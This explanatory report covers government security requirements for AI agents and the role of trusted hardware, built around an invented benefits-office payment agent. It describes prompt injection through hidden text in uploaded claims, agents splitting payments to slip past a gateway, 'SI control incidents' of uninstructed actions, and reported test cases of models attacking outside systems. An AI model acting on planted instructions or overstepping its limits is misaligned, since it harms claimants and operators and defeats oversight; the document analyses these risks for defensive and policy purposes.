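# Government security requirements for AI agents and what trusted hardware can do to meet them

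## AI agents, government rules and trusted hardware: the basics

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. Unlike a chatbot that only writes replies, an agent can open a file, query a database, send an email or order a payment, then use the result to decide on its next step, often with nobody watching. An agent's operator is the organisation that runs it and is responsible for it.

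Governments have begun to tell operators, through both laws and voluntary guidance, how to secure AI agents, how far to limit them and what records to keep. Trusted hardware could help operators meet these requirements. It consists of processors and security chips that can isolate a program from the rest of the computer, or sign a statement about which software the machine has loaded. It suits some of the requirements well but does nothing for others.

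### "Super intelligence" in US documents

The terms used in American guidance on agents have recently changed. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change existing regulations, contracts or grants. According to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers exactly the technologies that federal law already defines as AI. That definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the chapter on AI, covers any machine system that works towards goals set by people and can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a physical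 or virtual environment, which arguably includes a spam filter.

The term "super intelligence" already had a meaning, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, for the defence news site Defense One. AI researchers use it for a theoretical stage at which machines surpass people in every intellectual domain. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives both this meaning and the official one. Under the official meaning, an "SI agent" in a federal document is just an AI agent, of any ability.

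The order changes little for companies at present. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order amends no statute, imposes no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty. The firm does flag a provision that gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition of SI. Only Congress can adopt one, but a broader or narrower definition would change which products fall under every law that uses the term. Trump has since claimed that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission will soon make the new term mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* observed that he did not say for whom.

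The most important government body for this topic is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's work as guidelines, voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluations of what AI systems can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. It is not a regulator. An Associated Press story, published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, reported that the center had a budget of 10 million dollars a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent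 director.

Anyone looking for the American rules has to search under both names. CAISSI's page still lists an assessment under the CAISI label, while some much older pages now use the new term. For instance, NIST modified its long-standing AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. NASA is making the same change, and its May 2024 explainer is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024).

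### What an agent consists of

NIST had started to treat agents as a separate subject before the change of name. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (February 2026) describes them as AI "capable of autonomous actions" that should "function securely on behalf of users". For security, it helps to consider each part of an agent separately, because the parts fail in different ways and different parties often control them.

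An AI agent is built around a model, a trained program that takes in text or images and produces text. The model cannot act on other systems by itself. The harness is the software around the model that gives it information and tools and carries out its requests. The harness first sends the model its instructions, the task and a list of available tools. The model then produces a request in a fixed format, for instance to look up a certain claim number. The harness runs the look-up and returns the result, and the model produces its next request. This loop continues until the model produces a message saying the task is finished or the harness stops the loop.

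A tool is any function that the harness will run at the model's request, such as a database query, a web search or a payment order. Most tools connect to other systems that check who is making the request, so the agent also needs credentials, which work like keys and staff passes. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised organisations to catalogue these credentials before anything goes wrong. His list includes API keys (secret strings that identify a program to a service), service accounts (user accounts for software) and delegation tokens (which let one party act for another).

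Much of what an agent does wrong starts outside the model. The co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, gives an example in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had disclosed that its models attacked outside systems during security tests, and it mainly blamed harness and operational failures. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, the test machines were on the live internet. A model has no independent way to check whether its machine is online. It works from what the harness passes to it, while its tool calls affect whatever systems the machine can reach.

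### An invented example: the benefits office

The following case is invented, figures included, and serves as the running example. A public benefits office receives more claims than its staff can check. It runs an AI agent on a server that it rents from a cloud company. The agent reads each claim with its supporting documents, compares them with the office's records and decides whether money is due. The office has set these rules:

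- The agent may pay up to 500 euros on its own.
- A clerk must approve any larger sum.
- Every payment, whatever its size, passes a policy gateway, which is a component outside the agent that checks each requested action against fixed rules before it takes effect.

The office is the operator. The cloud company owns the machine, and its administrators could in principle inspect it or alter what runs there. Claimants depend on the outcome, and an auditor may ask the office to prove that it followed its own rules.

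### Why acting changes the security problem

Suppose the office had bought a system that only answers questions. A clerk would ask it whether a claim is valid, read the reply and decide whether to pay. A wrong answer would do harm only if the clerk acted on it. The agent makes payments itself, so if it wrongly approves a 400-euro claim, the money goes out within seconds and the office may never recover it.

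The bank confirms that the payment order carries a valid credential but does not examine the agent's reasons for sending it. Conventional access control was built to keep out people who lack permission, so it does not stop an agent that has permission.

Because an agent works quickly, small permissions can add up to large losses. An agent that wrongly approves 1,000 claims overnight at 500 euros each has spent half a million euros without exceeding its limit on any of them. It might also settle a claim of 1,500 euros in three payments of 500. A gateway that checks each payment in isolation would let all three through, and the clerk would see none of them.

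An agent can also be attacked through the material it reads. A claimant could use white text on a white page to hide an instruction in an uploaded document to treat the claim as already verified. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model follows text planted in its input as if it came from the operator. Prompt injection can make a system that only answers questions give a misleading reply, but with an agent it can give the attacker the use of the agent's credentials.

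On 16 October 2026 three US agencies, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents when organisations train and test agents. The central term is the "SI control incident", an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions. The AI system is the source of such an incident, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target.

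The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, and this gap matters to such an office. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that an action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. An agent's payment of a false claim may therefore be a control incident if the agent reasoned wrongly about its own limits. If hidden text in a document caused the same payment, the agencies class it as instructed and the term does not cover it, even though the office loses the same amount. The distinction makes sense for a laboratory that wants to know whether its model departs from instructions unprompted. The practices are addressed mainly to laboratories, though they may also apply to organisations that deploy agents. An operator with money at stake has to guard against both causes.

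The Mitiga co-founder's second complaint is that the agencies leave credentials off their list of layers to monitor. The practices list the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, but in TechRadar he calls credentials the layer through which a deployed agent actually acts. His company sells security services, so his emphasis calls for some caution. He is still right in the benefits office case, because the money moves when the bank accepts the credential.

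### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

The office can write its 500-euro limit into the gateway, but an auditor will want to know whether the gateway that ran in March included that limit. The office's own assurance is weak evidence. Cryptography provides stronger evidence, using two basic tools.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input, from a single word to an entire operating system, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same input always gives the same hash. Changing the limit in the gateway's rule file from 500 to 5000 gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as the first. An auditor who holds the hash of the approved file can therefore detect any change to it by hashing the file again. However, the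 hash doesn't show whether the rules in the file are correct.

A digital signature shows who vouches for a piece of data. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software hashes the message and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the message is true, and an agent that can read the private key can sign any message.

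The auditor also needs to know whose public key it is. Usually another party has confirmed this in a signed statement called a certificate, and someone else has vouched for that party's key in turn. For hardware, this chain ends at the root of trust, the component and key on which every later check depends. Typically the manufacturer places a secret in the chip during production and vouches for the matching public key. The auditor cannot verify the root with another check of the same kind, so the chain is useful only if the auditor trusts the manufacturer's design, factory and handling of keys.

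### Trusted execution environments

The office rents its server, so it also has to worry about the machine's owner and about anyone who breaks into the operating system. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, including the operating system. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual mechanism, in which an encryption engine encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. An intruder who controls the operating system and reads that memory finds only encrypted data. Intel, AMD and Arm have designed TEEs, and the large cloud companies rent them out.

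Descriptions of these products can mislead. RAND repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that keeps digital assets for clients, that hardware enclaves (another name for TEEs) are "tamper-proof against physical access", but no test accompanies the claim. The word "attestation" also has more than one meaning. RAND uses it for assurances about an AI model's performance, fairness or robustness, and a software vendor it cites uses it for documents recording that a company has approved a model. Remote attestation by hardware is much narrower. A chip signs hashes of the software it has loaded so that a distant party can check what is running. A supplier could therefore truthfully offer "attestation" in RAND's sense without offering the hardware kind.

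The isolation also works mainly in one direction, protecting the program inside from the rest of the machine. If the benefits agent runs in a TEE and decides to pay a false claim, the TEE will protect that decision from interference just as it would a correct one.

### Secrecy, evidence and prevention

Hardware might do three different things for a regulator, and sales material easily runs them together.

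A TEE can protect secrets. The office could keep claimants' records and the bank credential inside one, where the cloud company's staff can't reach them. This addresses a duty to keep personal data confidential, but it doesn't show what the agent does with the records.

Trusted hardware can give evidence of what is running. The chip hashes the gateway software and its rule file at start-up and signs the result, and the auditor compares the hashes with those of the approved version. The auditor can use this to answer the question about March, but only if someone requested the signed hashes at the time and kept them. If the hashes don't match, the payments still continue unless a person or system stops them.

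Trusted hardware can also make an action impossible, or at least block one route to it. To do this, the hardware has to control a step between the agent's request and its effect. Suppose the bank accepts only payment orders with the gateway's signature, and the signing key is stored in a chip that only the gateway can use. The bank will then reject any order from the agent that has not passed through the gateway. This protection depends heavily on the bank, which has to reject unsigned orders without exception. The agent might still persuade a clerk in writing to approve a payment of 5,000 euros by hand.

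If a rule requires keeping an agent within its authority, some component must block unauthorized actions before they happen. Encrypted memory and signed hashes can help protect that component, but they don't block the actions themselves.

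## Which security duties are legally binding

To judge whether a security duty is legally binding, it helps to ask who owes it, to whom, from what date and with what penalty. Very little of what governments have published about AI agents specifies all four. Some binding rules do apply to agents, but legislators wrote most of them to cover other subjects, such as decisions about people, software products or federal computer systems. These rules apply to an agent only when it falls within one of those subjects.

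The force of a security requirement also depends on its legal form. A statute or an EU regulation binds everyone within its scope. Below these are binding directives, which one public body issues to others under statutory powers. Procurement conditions bind only the companies that want to sell to a government. Voluntary guidance carries no penalty of its own, although customers, courts and insurers may hold an operator to it.

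### When the EU's AI Act applies to an agent

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) defines an AI system broadly enough to include agents, though it has no separate category for them. Most of its duties depend on what the system is for. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes the high-risk requirements as applying to agents that organisations deploy in high-risk areas, such as human resources. This is more accurate than a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), which lists "high-autonomy agents" among the systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The Act does not use autonomy as the test for that classification.

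A system is high-risk under Article 6 if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessor. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption.

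Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system (or has it developed) and puts its own name on it. A deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. An operator that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer. National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties. People affected by a decision can complain to the authority and, for most Annex III uses, demand an explanation from the deployer, but the Act gives them no right to compensation.

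Article 15 contains the main security requirement. The provider must design a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protections must address poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Hidden text in a benefits claim closely fits the description of an input designed to make the model err, although Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection by name. The system must also be resilient to its own errors and faults. The EU rule therefore covers both a payment that an attacker caused and one that the agent made through faulty reasoning. The US agencies' definition of an SI control incident leaves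 out the payment that an attacker caused.

Article 55 covers the largest general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and adequately protect both the model and the machines that hold it. The last duty protects the model against theft and tampering on the developer's side, but Article 55 does not require anyone to keep a deployed agent within a 500-euro limit.

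The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

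### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) binds manufacturers of software and hardware products that connect to a device or network, whatever the customer uses the product for. The manufacturer must sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, give it secure default settings, protect its programs and settings against unauthorised changes, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years.

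The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, before the other duties. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. This applies to products already on the market as well as new ones.

An organisation that writes a harness only for its own use has not put a product on the market, so the Act does not apply to that harness. The Act also generally does not cover a service that customers reach only through a website, unless the service is the remote part of a product that needs it to function. If a high-risk AI product meets this Act's essential requirements, the law treats it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The provider still has to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

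| EU duty | Who owes it | Applies from | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex III uses such as benefits decisions | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of world turnover |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products | Provider and deployer | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of world turnover |
| AI Act, Article 55 on the largest models | Model developer | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of world turnover |
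| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturer | 11 September 2026 | €15 million or 2.5% of world turnover |
| Cyber Resilience Act, product security | Manufacturer | 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% of world turnover |

The higher of the two figures is normally the ceiling, though the AI Act uses the lower one for small and medium-sized companies.

### The same agent paying benefits and paying invoices

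The hypothetical benefits agent is almost certainly high-risk. Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The office could hardly rely on the exemption for preparatory work, because the agent decides claims of up to 500 euros and pays them itself. Checking a claimant's income and circumstances probably also counts as profiling. The office might not be fined if it breaks the rules, because the AI Act lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine public bodies.

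Suppose the office uses the same model, harness and gateway to pay suppliers' invoices. An invoice can contain hidden text just as a claim can, and the agent could lose the same amount of money in the same way. But Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers, so Article 15 doesn't apply, even if the office raises the agent's limit to 50,000 euros. The Act classifies uses by their effect on people's rights, regardless of how much money the agent controls. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, if the office bought the harness as a product, the manufacturer has the same security duties in both cases.

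An agent can also become high-risk after purchase. If the office buys an agent that its vendor intended only for invoices and then uses it for benefit claims, Article 25 makes the office the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. Using the agent to rate the performance of the clerks who approve invoices would have a similar effect, because Annex III covers the monitoring of workers.

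Until December 2027, the office's main binding duties come from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk whenever an organisation processes personal data. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects, so refusing benefits automatically is legally riskier than paying them automatically. Company invoices contain much less personal data, so these rules affect the invoice agent less.

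### American statutes: the defence authorisation act

The United States has no general federal statute on the security of AI agents, but Congress has legislated for the military in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The act's AI security provisions impose duties first on officials.

Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The AGORA database of AI laws reproduces the provision in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must address prompt injection, tampering with models, data leaks and supply-chain attacks, and it must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Section 1512 also required the secretary to report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on gaps in the department's defences, including the risks from AI software that staff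 use without authorisation.

Section 1513 should eventually bind companies. The secretary must write a security framework and then change the defence procurement rules so that contractors who develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department have to follow it. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, which include classified and many military systems. Congress set no deadline for the framework or the rule change, only for a progress report after 180 days. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the requirements are also to enter the department's contractor certification programme once the framework exists. No rule change appears to have followed by late 2026, so contractors do not yet have any duties under section 1513 itself.

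The overview in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under section 1512, but Congress put them in section 1513, so the statute is the safer source for these provisions. The overview is still useful for neighbouring ones. Section 1532, for example, bars the department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and from certain countries, with case-by-case waivers. That prohibition is firm, but it depends on the system's origin, not on how the operator secures it.

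Section 6601 of the NDAA, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by other states. The section does not require anyone to follow that guidance.

Congress may add more binding duties. The Institute for Law & AI describes drafts of the fiscal 2027 act with provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities. According to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress had not passed the act by 17 November 2026, and control of both chambers was about to change.

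### What binds federal agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding operational directives to civilian federal agencies. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), federal law requires these agencies to comply, but the directives do not apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), issued on 2 June 2026, gave CISA 30 days to release directives and other guidance. It directs CISA to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, expand AI-enabled defensive tools and make security tools easier to obtain. It does not tell CISA to regulate AI agents. Agents appear by name only in the section on crime, which tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.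 Another section sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to powerful models, and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Directive 26-04, which CISA issued eight days after the order, tells agencies to patch software according to risk. Agencies must consider whether the public can reach the machine, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control they would gain. CISA (2026) notes in its announcement that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and an attack. If a federal agency ran the benefits agent, the directive would determine how quickly the agency had to patch the server, but it would not restrict which payments the agent could make. No directive on agents themselves appears to have followed.

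These directives are binding, but CISA cannot compel agencies to follow them or punish those that don't. ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* describes how the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reviewed an earlier directive on cloud security. The inspector general found that 88 of 102 civilian agencies had not adopted the required safeguards by the deadline of 20 June 2025, and 40 had not submitted a complete inventory of their cloud accounts on time. CISA had held more than 80 outreach sessions and reported non-compliance to the White House budget office. The inspector general made no formal recommendations, citing CISA's lack of enforcement powers under current law.

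The budget office's Memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, gave agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards, including testing, monitoring and human oversight, for "high-impact" uses of AI, or stop those uses. High-impact uses include AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions about people's access to important government services. An American version of the benefits agent would almost certainly qualify, while the invoice agent probably would not. The memorandum thus separates high-impact uses from others roughly as the EU does, and like the EU's rules it gives little guidance on which security technology to use.

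### Conditions on government business

Directive 26-04 binds contractors only through their contracts with agencies. CISA has told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or run their systems, as the law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

Cloud companies face a more definite consequence. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, responded to the directive by bringing forward its own rules on vulnerabilities from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. Under FedRAMP's notice (2026), a provider that misses the date can keep its certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. Providers must also assume that attackers can automate the exploitation of any flaw unless they have evidence to the contrary. A cloud company can therefore lose access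 to federal customers over a requirement that a federal agency could neglect without any penalty from CISA.

For years, a contract clause called DFARS 252.204-7012 has required defence contractors to protect certain unclassified defence information according to NIST Special Publication 800-171, a catalogue of 110 security requirements. Contractors must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The clause covers an AI agent that handles such information on a contractor's system, just as it would cover an email server. A contractor that knowingly misstates its compliance in order to get paid risks liability under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss.

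Independent checking of these duties has weakened. The second phase of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification was due to require many contractors to get certified by an independent assessor from November 2026. The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended the move to that phase on 13 July. A procurement memo from the Department of War (2026) keeps the 800-171 baseline in force and lets purchasing offices ask for self-assessments. Congress told the secretary to build the section 1513 framework on this programme where feasible, so future AI requirements may also rely on self-assessment.

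The General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing across the government, has proposed a contract clause specifically for AI that would require contractors to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. Crowell & Moring described the clause as a proposal in May 2026, and it would bind contractors only once it is in their contracts.

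### Guidance without penalties, including Singapore's and China's

The documents that deal most directly with agents have the least legal force. On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand (the "Five Eyes" countries) published joint guidance on adopting agents carefully. It is voluntary, as are the ten incident practices that three American agencies issued in October.

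Some documents mix advice with references to binding rules. On 30 November CISA warned that attackers were using agents against federal bodies and critical infrastructure. Its recommendations are not binding, but MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* says the warning refers to Directive 26-04, which civilian agencies must follow anyway.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. Ignoring the framework is not in itself an offence and carries no fine. A company in Singapore that lets an agent leak customers' records could still break the Personal Data Protection Act, which requires reasonable security and allows fines of up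 to 1 million Singapore dollars or 10% of local turnover, whichever is higher. That act does not cover public agencies, so a benefits office would be subject to the government's separate data rules.

China's internet regulator and two economic ministries released a policy on AI agents on 8 May 2026. Crowell & Moring describe it as combining standardised safety principles with a strong push for adoption, as part of a national plan to bring AI into 90% of key industries by 2030. The policy guides officials and industry, but it isn't a statute and sets no fines of its own. Ministries can turn its principles into binding rules later. Operators of agents in China face penalties mainly under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the rules for generative AI services offered to the public. A company that depends on the same ministries for approvals may still have good reason to comply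 with the policy.

### Whether any binding text requires hardware attestation

The AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, sections 1512 and 1513 of the NDAA, and Executive Order 14409 all describe results, such as resistance to tampering or an appropriate level of security, and leave the choice of technology open. None of them requires operators to use hardware-based remote attestation.

The Cyber Resilience Act and Directive 26-04 both refer to attestation, but in senses that don't involve a chip signing anything. The Act provides for voluntary "security attestation" of free and open-source software, which means a programme for assessing that software. The directive requires agencies to "attest" every quarter to the internet addresses they expose, which means making a formal statement.

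The closest thing to a hardware requirement is Defense Department Instruction 8500.01, from 2014, which calls for new department computers to include a Trusted Platform Module where the technology is available. This security chip can store and sign measurements, but installing it does not oblige anyone to request those measurements or compare them with approved values. A supplier who claims that the law requires hardware attestation for AI agents should therefore be able to point to a clause in a particular contract. Attestation could plausibly help meet Article 15, but an operator could also try to meet it by other means.

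### How voluntary guidance gains legal effect

The most direct way to make security guidance binding is to write it into a contract. NIST cannot fine a defence contractor for ignoring Special Publication 800-171, but the contractor must comply because a clause in its contract incorporates the document. Private customers can do the same. The benefits office could require its vendor to follow the Five Eyes guidance, and could then sue for breach of contract if the vendor ignored it. Mayer Brown expect the parties to such contracts to negotiate which security frameworks apply and what evidence of compliance the vendor must supply.

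The contract's definition of an incident needs careful wording, because copying an existing definition also copies its gaps. The National Law Review expects the term "SI control incident" to shape contracts and insurance questionnaires. If the office's contract required the vendor to report only those incidents, the vendor would have no duty to report a payment caused by hidden text in a claim. Mayer Brown advises parties to consider whether their definition includes prompt injection. Including it would close this gap.

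Guidance can also affect a negligence claim, in which the injured party must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A court may treat official guidance as evidence of what a careful operator would have done, but need not treat every departure from it as negligent. The National Law Review's lawyers predict that the October practices will become a benchmark in this way. A defendant could point out, however, that the practices mainly address organisations that train or test agents.

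Courts can require more precautions than an industry commonly takes. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. No statute required radios and few tug owners supplied them, but the court still held the owners responsible because reliable sets were cheap and available. A claimant might one day make a similar argument about hardware attestation, but would have to show that it was affordable and would have prevented the loss. Prevention would be difficult to show if the agent was running approved software and made a bad decision.

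Insurers give guidance force by asking on application forms whether operators follow it. An operator that wrongly answers yes may lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued a customer, International Control Services, over its statement that it used multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Questions about agents' permissions could have the same effect.

Regulators can use guidance to interpret rules that already bind a company. Mayer Brown describes October 2025 guidance from New York's financial regulator as requiring firms to address AI in their vendor contracts. The guidance gets its legal force from the regulator's existing cybersecurity regulation. A bank that disregarded the guidance would be liable if it had broken the regulation, and the guidance would make the violation easier to prove.

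### The case against mandatory rules

The main argument against binding rules is that they slow down useful technology. Congress addressed this concern in section 1513, which requires the secretary to weigh the security benefit against the harm of slowing AI development before imposing requirements on contractors. The White House takes a stronger position and has also objected to international rules. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation.

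There is also a technical argument that the right control depends on the task. I find it more persuasive than a general appeal to innovation. Mayer Brown gives the example of human review, which may be necessary when an agent makes decisions about consumers but could hinder a tool that has to stop an automated attack within seconds. A law that required human approval for every agent action would make such a tool much less useful. The Five Eyes agencies acknowledge that security standards and evaluation methods are not yet mature, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late. Legislators who required a particular kind of attestation now might write a method with serious weaknesses into law.

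These points count more against detailed technical mandates than against binding duties in general. Article 15 sets a result and leaves the method open, and section 1513 calls for requirements tailored to the contractor's task. Voluntary rules also let the operator decide whether to follow them, however good the standards are, and the people who bear the loss often have no say. For example, a claimant whose benefits an agent wrongly stops did not choose the vendor or negotiate the contract. But a mandatory rule helps that claimant only if someone can enforce it, and the 88 agencies that missed CISA's cloud deadline were already under a binding directive.

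## What the duties ask for: identity, limited authority, containment and shutdown

Three voluntary documents from 2026 give the most detailed official advice on securing AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the Five Eyes guidance of 1 May, covers agents in ordinary organisations, from design to daily operation. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, 2026), which three US agencies issued on 16 October, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for managing agents' identities and permissions.

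In their guidance, the Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) repeats this advice. The benefits office would depart from it by running its agent, because a claim file contains details of someone's income and perhaps their health, and a wrong refusal could leave that person unable to pay the rent. If the office runs the agent anyway, it has even more reason to apply the rest of the guidance.

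### An identity of the agent's own

An agent has its own identity if other systems can reliably tell it apart from every person and every other program. This requires a unique identifier and a credential that only the agent uses. The operator also needs a record linking both to whoever is responsible for the agent.

Many organisations skip this step and let the agent log in as an employee. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains that the log then shows that the employee's account opened a record, but not whether the employee or the agent did it. If a clerk denies making a payment, the office can't settle the question. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that shared credentials are especially harmful where a transaction needs non-repudiation, meaning undeniable proof of who carried it out.

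An API key or a simple access token works for anyone who presents it, so someone who copies the benefits agent's token from a settings file can send payment orders in its name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and both ends of every connection to prove who they are. In this procedure, called mutual TLS, each side signs data from that particular connection with its private key, so a thief cannot reuse a recording of an earlier connection.

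The agencies also recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, comparing it regularly with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The comparison would expose an agent that one department had set up without telling the others.

Consumer services are harder to secure because a shop does not control its customers' agents. If a customer gives an agent a password, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. According to NIST, work on separate credentials for such agents is still at an early stage. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles.

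### Delegated authority

Delegation means giving an agent permission to act for a person or organisation without handing over that party's own credentials. A usable delegation specifies who gave the authority, which agent received it, what it covers and when it ends. For one night's work at the benefits office, it might contain these terms:

- **Given by:** the head of payments
- **Given to:** the benefits agent, identified by its public key
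- **Task:** decide the claims in tonight's queue
- **Limit:** up to 500 euros per claim, paid only to the account registered for that claim
- **Expires:** 6 a.m.

An authorisation server can put these terms into a signed token, which the harness presents with each request. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, works roughly like this when someone lets an app read their calendar without giving it their password. But ordinary OAuth permissions tend to be broad, such as "may make payments". NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets software request much more specific permissions.

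Each time an agent delegates authority, it should pass on less than it has. If the benefits agent starts a second agent to read a claimant's documents, the second agent needs access to those documents but not permission to make payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also bar agents from changing their own privileges, and they want each delegation to expire at a set time and every grant in the chain to be recorded.

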